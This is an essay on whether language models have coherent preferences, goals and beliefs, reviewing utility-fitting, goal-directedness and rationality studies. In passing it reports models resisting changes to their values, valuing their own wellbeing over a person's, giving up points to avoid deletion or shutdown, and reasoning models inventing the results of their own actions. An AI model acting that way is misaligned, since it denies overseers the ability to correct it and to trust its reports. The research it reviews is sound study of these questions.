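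"Utility Engineering" tested for expected utility by adding lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. As models became more capable, the utility fitted to a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The paper also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and did so better in larger models.

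Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less willing to accept changes to their values, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

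These exchange rates rest on a further calculation. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

utility = a × ln N + b.

If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, but Japan's is higher by 2.3, then one Japanese life has the same utility as e^(2.3/a) American lives. That is about 10 American lives with a slope of 1, about 3 with a slope of 2, and about 100 with a slope of 0.5. When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, its curves are flatter, and the same gap between countries produces a larger ratio. The ten-to-one ratio therefore partly measures how poorly GPT-4o's choices tracked the number of lives.

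### Option order, wording and forced choice

Some models keep giving the same letter when the two options are swapped. On pairs where they had no firm choice, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Such answers might express no preference at all. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always picking A is how a model expresses indifference when it may answer only A or B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new choices much better. The pattern was also rarer in larger models.

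The better predictions justify the averaging, but they don't show that the model is indifferent. Averaging would also improve predictions if the model had failed to compare the outcomes and chosen a letter by default, or if it had a preferential gap like the woman with the Fabergé egg. Slightly improving one option would help distinguish indifference from these cases, as with the egg.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, replaced A and B with other labels, and put the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But none of these variations changed the situation in the question, and models are more sensitive to changes in the story around a choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than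 twice as likely to choose a premium product when a cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. The largest effect came from describing the purchase as a special treat, which is a good reason to buy something better. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account is a much worse reason, but it still made the premium choice 36% more common. People show similar effects.

Forced choice is harder to defend. A model that may answer only A or B can't answer "no preference", so the method will produce a ranking whether or not the model had one beforehand. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but acknowledge that decisive answers could still be random. The low rate of cycles rules out randomness, but the model could still be working out an answer only because the prompt requires one.

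### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar object that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without describing any values behind them. If a model prefers a decent generator to a gift of cash, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the cash. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They removed ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times and swapping the options in half of the trials.

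Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each step over the alternative. The curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for the pre-trained version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model could prefer the decent generator to the cash, the cash to the excellent generator, and the excellent generator to the decent one, which is a cycle.

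Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. Here is the share of curves that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model scored highest in both columns, and reasoning raised the smallest model's score above what the largest model scored without reasoning. But reasoning doesn't reliably raise scores, since GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with it.

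The test is strict because a single drop makes the whole curve fail. If each of a curve's six upward steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, only about 61% of curves would pass, so the average result is compatible with a model that responds correctly to most improvements. A simple statistical curve that can only rise fitted the models' choices closely. The pre-trained GLM-4.5 may also look worse than it is, because the researchers scored it by its output probabilities, where even a tiny decrease counts as a drop.

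The test is also lenient about flat curves. A model that always chose the cash would pass, however good the generator became. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from one step to the next, and it showed a statistically clear upward trend in fewer cases than any other model, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues found something that *Utility Engineering* missed, because three outcomes picked from a varied list will seldom include two versions of the same thing.

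### Paying a price

Preferences should also show in what an agent gives up. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points. In five versions, it added that choosing 3 would bring a penalty for the model itself: deletion, shutdown, less computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and sampled 50 answers at each level. A model that dislikes deletion should choose 3 at level 0 and switch to 2 at some higher level.

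The level had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 combinations as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points only to avoid deletion, and did so as soon as the level rose above 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the level reached about 4.5, then switched abruptly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to shift smoothly, and only when the penalty restricted its capabilities.

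The count of 5 coherent cases understates how orderly the models' choices were. GPT-4o's choices swung across the full range as the threat of deletion increased, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady. Many of the 26 cases without a trade-off may also be coherent. The prompt gave the model a goal, and a model that takes 3 points whatever happens to it pursues that goal consistently, so its choices fit a utility function in which only points matter.

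If models avoided shutdown only because it would keep them from earning more points, they should stop avoiding it in the last round. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by repeating the game with a note that this was the final round. The results didn't fit that explanation. This is weak evidence that the models have a real aversion to shutdown, because an erratic model's results wouldn't fit the explanation either.

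### Does a preferred outcome motivate a model?

A person who wants something will usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between policies and between saving different numbers of people of various religions or nationalities, or of various animals. The utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. A forum post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that the models again ranked some groups of people far above others, such as atheists and Muslims above Christians.

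The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version of each prompt, this outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, they judged the work done for the higher-ranked outcome better 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), close to the 50% expected by chance.

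Zhou and Ackerman used the same judges to check that the quality of the work could change at all:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first did better |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks high | Success funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model a "world-class" writer or translator | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
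| Success funds something harmful | Nothing at stake | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better essays than they did for their favourite outcomes. Larger gaps in utility made no difference to essay quality, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than they did in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing didn't help either.

This result is awkward even for behaviourists, who regard a utility function as a summary of an agent's choices. How well to write is also a choice, and if we count it, the function that describes a model's answers to questions about saving lives doesn't describe its behaviour when lives depend on its work. It's hard to explain this by saying that the model dislikes the effort more than it values the lives, because the same model makes the effort when a prompt merely urges it to.

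The models may not have believed that anyone would be saved. A person who reads the same promise in an obviously artificial exercise might not try harder either. In the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader noted how hard it is to convince a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The reply was that a more pointed prompt would let the models infer what the researchers wanted, and that other researchers can try other tasks. Models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they don't ignore consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not take them from the models' own rankings. If the models had ranked these outcomes at the very bottom, their utilities would have predicted this part of their behaviour.

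Utilities may also predict some kinds of behaviour and not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found, in Zhou and Ackerman's summary, that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires with their moves in strategic games and found that the two matched only partly. In the questionnaires, every model put a high weight on environmental outcomes, and the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff than their moves in the games suggested. The models showed little concern about inequality in either setting.

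Given these differences between settings, it makes sense to estimate a model's preferences from the kind of decisions one wants to predict. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues do this by asking a model for its probabilities and a decision, then calculating which utilities would best explain its decisions. This works only if the model's decisions are based on roughly the probabilities it states, which is uncertain.

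### A preference, a judgement or a way of answering

Suppose a model reliably ranks a fall in global poverty above a kayak. It may want poverty to fall. Or it may want nothing and only judge that a fall in poverty would be better, as a wine judge can rank two bottles she has no wish to drink. Or it may have learned how people tend to answer such questions, and its answers may be consistent because people's answers are.

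Mazeika and colleagues themselves provide a reason to take the last possibility seriously. They told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. The model presumably didn't acquire Trump's desires when it read his name. It could produce an orderly ranking for a person it was imitating, so an orderly ranking in its usual role as an assistant might be an imitation too. (Whether that role can have preferences of its own is a separate matter.)

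If a model judges one outcome to be better than another, and doesn't merely have a way of answering, it should keep that judgement when the better outcome improves, when the question no longer asks for a letter, and when the cue is a gift card. The models do this fairly well but not perfectly. They recognise the better of two generators almost every time, but their choices sometimes don't reflect the difference when the alternative is cash. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give the A-or-B answers of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Before retraining, its answers to open questions matched its utilities 36.6% of the time. Afterwards, they matched its new utilities 30.0% of the time. This suggests that the ranking isn't wholly tied to the form of the question, though both figures are low.

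Distinguishing a judgement from a preference takes a different kind of evidence. The wine judge will recommend the better bottle to anyone who asks, but she won't cross town to buy it. Similarly, we should expect a system that only judges to give advice about donations, but doing better work for a cause it favours would be a sign that it has preferences. On this reading, the results of Slama and colleagues and those of Zhou and Ackerman are consistent, because the models' rankings guide what they recommend but have little influence on how hard they work. Refusals are ambiguous evidence, because a model may refuse a request that it judges to be wrong, or one that resembles those its developers trained it to refuse.

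Choices that nobody has asked the model to evaluate would be stronger evidence. An agent booking a hotel for a user could find two equally good rooms at the same price, one of them in a hotel that gives money to a cause the model ranks highly. If the agent picked that hotel, it might only be judging what the user would like. But if it kept picking that hotel when the price rose, despite an instruction to find the cheapest room, and paid more for causes it ranked higher, the ranking would be acting as a preference.

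Defenders of model preferences can reply that people don't always act on theirs. Many people who say they would rather be fit than watch television still watch television. We don't conclude that they have no preference for being fit, so one failure to act shouldn't show that a model has none. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that words and actions always match, but it is less convincing as an explanation of these results. People who neglect their fitness are usually tired or have a rival desire, and most of them make some effort on some days. Zhou and Ackerman found no rival motive that could explain why models work harder when told to but not for an outcome they rank highly, and any average effect of the outcome was at most small.

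There is also evidence that people's answers predict their behavior better than models' answers do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports that experiments have confirmed a correlation between people's choices in such questionnaires and their behavior in strategic settings. Nobody had confirmed this for language models, and the results for models were the opposite. But strategic games differ from essay competitions, so a direct comparison would require people to rank causes and then write grant abstracts for a sponsor who promises to fund one of them. If their abstracts were no better for the causes they ranked highest, the models' failure to try harder would be weak evidence about whether models have preferences.

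## Can a model be judged by a goal it has been given?

Researchers can give a model a goal and judge how well its choices serve that goal, without having to know what the model wants. Suppose the chatbot that declined the rain ticket had been told to "finish with as much money as possible on average, and count every cent the same." At a 60% chance of rain, buying the ticket gains 10 cents on average, so declining would serve the goal badly, and a dislike of gambling would no longer excuse it.

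This approach removes the need to find out whether the model has preferences of its own, but not the need for something like beliefs. Whether buying serves the goal depends on the chance of rain. If researchers use the true chance, they also test the model's knowledge of the weather, and if they use the model's own estimate, they have to measure it first. The instruction must also guide the model's choices, but the model may ignore it or weigh it against habits from post-training.

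### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it maximises that function. The supposition has to allow for mistakes, so for a single choice they use the rule

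probability of an action = e^(β × its expected utility) ÷ the sum of e^(β × expected utility) over all actions.

When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the best action more and more reliably. For any given level of success, this rule describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, and so assumes as little as possible about the system. The researchers find the β that best predicts what the system does, then calculate

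goal-directedness = average log probability of its actions under that β − average log probability under random choice.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the best β predicts this with a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

Best β: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice: ln 0.5 = −0.69

Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

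A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that ignored it would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance. Judging a model by an assigned goal requires that minus sign, because otherwise a model that reliably did the opposite of what it was told would get the maximum score.

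The triviality objection applies here too. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They recommend looking at effects beyond the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Researchers can use an assigned goal to decide which effects to count.

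The researchers tested the measure only on simple simulated agents that cross a grid while avoiding a cliff. Scores fell as the agents' moves became more random. Scores also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even for agents that moved perfectly, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might run the wrong way a fifth of the time however hard it tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how far a model uses the abilities it has:

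goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Random pairs average 16 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, but it measures blocks well enough that it could average 17.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 16) ÷ (17.5 − 16), or 0.67. If 17 cm were the best it could average, it would score 1, even though a perfect builder would reach 18 cm.

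The researchers estimated the models' abilities from smaller tasks. In their simulated world, each measurement of a block is off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, and a model can measure any number of times. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that misjudged blocks by the same amounts but always chose the two that seemed tallest. In other tasks, a model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build them while the program randomly changed some of the model's actions and inserted passages from Wikipedia.

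Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement it was given, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from what its abilities allowed.

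In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built the tower without taking them. This resembles the incoherence of the man who intends to shop but not to get on his bike, though only if the model was aiming to build the best tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and a model that balanced a good tower against a quick finish might have been sensible to skip the extra measurements.

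The method also relies on the assumption that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. A model that was equally careless on both would get a high score, because the researchers would mistake its carelessness for a lack of ability. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

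### Tests from economics

Economists have long tested whether a person's purchases fit some goal, without assuming which one. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes, and makes two choices:

| Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket chosen | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 points |
| 2 points | 1 point | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 points |

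Each time, the shopper could have bought the other basket and had 20 points left for more food. If more food is always better, the first choice implies that the first basket is better, and the second implies the reverse. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, even one that runs through several baskets, some utility function on which more is better explains all the choices. His efficiency score measures how serious the contradictions are, and choices without any score 1. The score here is 0.80 because the contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 20% of the budget.

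In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 and 347 Americans. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. Depending on the task, it divided points between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. Each score covers 25 choices, and the table shows the averages.

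| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the standard version of the task. It became much less consistent when the researchers gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the available baskets were the same. It also did worse when it had to pick one of eleven baskets. People's scores fell less in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the task was unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on common patterns in text, such as splitting things equally or choosing all or nothing.

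Later work tested more kinds of rationality. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided rational decision-making into many small elements, some of which depend on others, and tested 14 models. The benchmark combines a model's scores with a rubric supplied by the user to produce a report card. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews other tests. One study found that models widely violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but did substantially better with more reasoning. Another found that giving a model an expert role, such as economist, made its purchases less consistent.

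Andrews proposes using results like Afriat's to test and train models, because they cover everything a standard of rationality implies about a given set of choices. If a model's purchases pass Afriat's test, no other test of the same purchases could show that they fail to maximise utility. For investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, a similar theorem states exactly when the choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Andrews found no study that had applied this theorem to language models. He warns that a model could pass and still have terrible probabilities and utilities. A shopper told to buy as much meat as possible could pass Afriat's test by buying only tomatoes every time.

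### Following a stated trade-off

To judge a model by an assigned goal, researchers have to compare its choices with that particular goal. Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where models could diagnose an illness, clear the patient or defer the decision. Suppose the prompt says that a missed illness costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, the expected costs are:

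Diagnose: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Clear: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

Defer: 0.5

The model should defer. If it keeps diagnosing such patients, it is acting as if the penalty for deferring were greater than 0.7. The researchers worked backwards in this way to fit penalties to each model's decisions.

When the prompt didn't specify costs, the fitted costs predicted 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The models' own answers about their costs predicted only 24% to 60%. When the prompt specified costs, the fitted costs usually moved towards them, but sometimes stopped short, overshot or moved the wrong way. The fitted costs were most often close to the specified ones for GPT-5 with more reasoning.

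A model might fall short because it hasn't adopted the stated costs or because it applies them badly. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs completely and kept its own probabilities. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. When the researchers used the costs that the model seemed to have adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. They infer that the models fell short mostly because they adopted the stated costs imperfectly. This is plausible, but the second correlation was bound to be higher because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions whose results they then predicted.

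The experiments also showed that a model's apparent goal can change when the information in its prompt changes. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models behave as if deferring had become less desirable, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation. A researcher who tries to correct only a model's beliefs may therefore change its goal as well.

### Serving a person described in words

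Users usually describe what they want without giving a utility function, and some systems ask a language model to turn such a description into numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such numbers are consistent with each other. They gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

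Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $340, and the model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for A and $500 for B. A is then worth $100 more to the person than its price and B $160 more, so B's price could rise by $60 before the person became indifferent between them. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how large that rise could be, no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

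The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with three descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. They asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers. For five models, no single utility function could reproduce the averages for any of the nine descriptions. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, clearly failed for only four descriptions, but its errors were among the largest, so its answers may have been too variable for the test to detect more failures. Even with the best-fitting utility function, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

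In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of questions clearly favoured different offers. In those cases, a booking program that used the model's answers would choose a different offer depending on how its programmer phrased the question.

Chance differences in how a model reads a description can't explain this. If it sometimes answered for a thrifty traveller and sometimes for an extravagant one, its average answers would fit the average of the two travellers' values. The kind of question must have changed the values themselves. But the test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask any people the same questions. If the assumption about the dollar holds, their results show that a model's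 answers can't all be right about the person described, but not that the person's own answers would be more consistent.

### Instruments and agents

A sceptic could object that these studies measure how useful a model is as an instrument, not how rational it is. A satnav also pursues a goal that someone gives it, but if it directs a driver to the wrong place, we call it faulty, not irrational.

Defenders can reply that rational choice theory has never specified where an agent's goals must come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply equally whether an agent's preferences come from upbringing, advertising or an employer. Someone who bids at an auction for a client didn't choose the goal, but we can still call her irrational if she wants to win the painting for him and stops bidding far below his limit for no reason.

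The reply shows that a borrowed goal can be enough for rationality, but not that an assigned goal is. The bidder has made the client's goal her own for the afternoon. If she stopped early because she cared more about catching her train, she would be letting her client down, but she might be perfectly rational. The theory doesn't specify where an agent's ends come from, but it requires that the agent have them. A model that disregards the goal in its prompt is therefore disobedient or defective, and it is irrational only if it had taken up the goal. Good performance doesn't prove that a model has taken up the goal, because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, a system with different aims may be helpful because helpfulness serves those aims.

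Persistence is some evidence that a model has taken up a goal. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, after which the models could give up or start again. Except among the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more inclined to rebuild. But a satnav also persists by finding a new route after a missed turn, and changing the route is all it can do. A model would provide better evidence if it also gathered missing information and abandoned plans that had stopped working, without being told to do either. This makes Gemini 1.5 Pro's decision not to measure again hard to classify. If we treat it as a sign that the model never fully took up the goal of building the best tower, we have less reason to call it irrational.

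## Does the standard apply to the weights, the conversation or the character?

Researchers who test a language model for coherence compare at least two of its answers and assume, perhaps wrongly, that one agent gave them both. Suppose a user asks a model to play a woman who thinks her house is haunted, and it writes, "There is a ghost in the attic." The user then asks it to play her sceptical brother, and it writes, "There is no ghost in the attic." Someone who sincerely made both statements would be incoherent, but the sister and brother are two people who disagree. An actor who played both parts wouldn't be incoherent either, because she wouldn't be stating her own beliefs.

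Answers can also conflict without any role-play. A chatbot might put tomorrow's chance of rain in Oxford at 60% in one conversation and 30% in another. This is incoherent only if the same subject (the thing that has the beliefs) gave both answers. Many experiments on coherence face this issue. Yamin and colleagues, for example, asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so a mismatch between them is incoherent only if the same subject gave both.

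There are four main candidates for the subject:

- The weights, which all conversations with a model share.
- A single conversation, meaning the weights as they run on one context window.
- A character, such as the helpful assistant, which can reappear in many conversations and can give way to another character within one.
- Nothing at all. The model produces text, and nobody has the beliefs that the text expresses.

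They give different verdicts on who is speaking:

| Candidate | Two characters in one conversation | One character in two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One subject | One subject |
| The conversation | One subject | Two subjects |
| The character | Two subjects | One subject |
| Nothing | No subject | No subject |

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem. They report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, as interpretationists, look for a subject whose behaviour we can predict by attributing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system too finely. The behaviour of too broad a subject will vary so much that no set of beliefs fits it. If we choose too narrow a subject, every contradiction becomes a disagreement between two subjects, so an observer who assigned each sentence to a new subject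 could never find a model incoherent. Similarly, an observer who counts the rejected pizza topping as part of the outcome can never find a cyclic preference.

### A fictional speaker

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Fintan Mallory (2023) argues that we can make sense of chatbots without supposing that anyone is speaking. On this view, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning in a game of make-believe, where a prop determines what the players should imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever its grower intended, and a chatbot's text can similarly lead us to imagine a speaker.

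Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded. Mallory thinks she could have been imagining a listener while knowing there wasn't one. People can also learn facts from make-believe. If someone tells us that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we learn where it is, even though Italy isn't a boot.

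If Mallory is right, nobody is being irrational when a chatbot says "60%" and declines the rain ticket, although the character we imagine may be. In one Sherlock Holmes story Dr Watson was shot in the shoulder, and in another he was shot in the leg, so readers conclude that Arthur Conan Doyle forgot. A chatbot's contradictions don't have an author like Doyle, so the chatbot is more like a map that shows Crotone in two places, which is faulty but neither rational nor irrational.

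This argument doesn't rule out beliefs inside the network. Mallory separates the meaning of a chatbot's words from the content of its internal states. A parrot's brain, similarly, may represent things even if the parrot's words mean nothing. Mallory also limits the theory to the chatbots that existed at the time. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) goes further and treats the assistant itself as a fictional character that the model generates. It objects that realists, who think the model really has the character's mental states, can't explain how training would produce those states. Hofweber and colleagues' account of truth-oriented training is one attempt to explain this, at least for beliefs.

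Fictionalism is hard to refute with evidence about behaviour, because a well-written character is predictable too. But a fictionalist who wants to call a character consistent must still decide whether the assistant in one conversation is the same character as the assistant in the next.

### The weights and the conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which may or may not be real beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he denies that the quasi-agent is the model itself, partly because a model's behavior varies so much between contexts that no single description of its beliefs fits. Goldstein and Lederman agree.

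Suppose one user pastes in a forecast of storms and the model puts the chance of rain at 90%, while another pastes in a forecast of clear skies and it says 5%. Both answers may be sensible, but they would contradict each other if the standard applied to the weights. The weights still matter, because they explain why the model names Paris as the capital of France in almost every conversation. But it is fair to call the weights incoherent only when the model gives conflicting answers in conversations that contain the same evidence.

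The hardware is no better a candidate, because one part of a reply may run on a server in New York and the next on a server in Texas, and a single chip may serve several users at once. Chalmers therefore favours something virtual. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart that a shopper can fill and return to.

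The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies that this continuity is an illusion. He thinks the only links between one run of the network and the next are the text so far and the unchanged weights. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also keeps some of its internal results for each token and uses them when it processes later ones. For example, Claude plans rhymes in advance. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its plan to end the next line with "rabbit" influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The word "rabbit" was not yet in the text, so the model was carrying forward something like an intention. This seems a good reply to Birch, at least for a representationalist.

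Beckmann and Butlin also use the example to disagree with Chalmers about services that switch models during a conversation. Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent survives the switch because the new model takes over the text, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind replaces the old one. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit".

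Suppose a service sends the rain question to one model and the ticket offer to another. For Chalmers, one quasi-agent may have contradicted itself, whereas for Beckmann and Butlin, two minds disagreed. The switch only partly excuses the inconsistency, because the second model can read the first one's "60%". Like a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient, it should either act on the estimate or reject it.

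A conversation is usually stable enough for us to attribute beliefs to it, and it can respond to evidence in a way that the weights can't. But if the standard applied only within a conversation, we could never call a model incoherent for giving different answers in different conversations, even when the conversations were identical up to the answer.

### Copying a conversation

Researchers can measure how much of a model's opinion belongs to a particular conversation by copying the conversation and continuing each copy separately. Smolin and Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, as a follow-up to their main study. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of the main study's three domains.

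For each case, they sampled five passages of the model reasoning about how likely the event was, without telling it to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each one, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. This gave 25 answers per case, and 750 per model in each domain.

They wanted to know how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from the passage of reasoning. Here is a smaller example with two passages and two answers after each:

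| Passage | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50%, 70% | 60% |
| Second | 30%, 50% | 40% |

The overall average is 50%. The four answers differ from it by 0, 20, 20 and 0 points, so their variance, the average squared difference, is 200. The passage averages each differ from it by 10 points, so their variance is 100. The passage therefore accounts for half of the variation. In Smolin and Wilder's results, the share was typically close to half.

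They also sampled 20 passages per case, asked the main study's 16 questions after each one, and again predicted decisions from probability judgements and probability judgements from decisions. The predictions were generally better when both kinds of answer followed the same passage, sometimes by a wide margin. When the two kinds followed different passages about the same case, the predictions usually still had some success.

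These results are some evidence for treating a conversation as a subject, because a model seems to form an opinion as it reasons and then act on it. But they also suggest that conversations have much in common because they use the same weights. The figure of one half may overstate how much the conversations differ, since it leaves out the variation between cases. Estimates from two conversations could agree almost perfectly about which patients are at high risk and still differ slightly for each patient.

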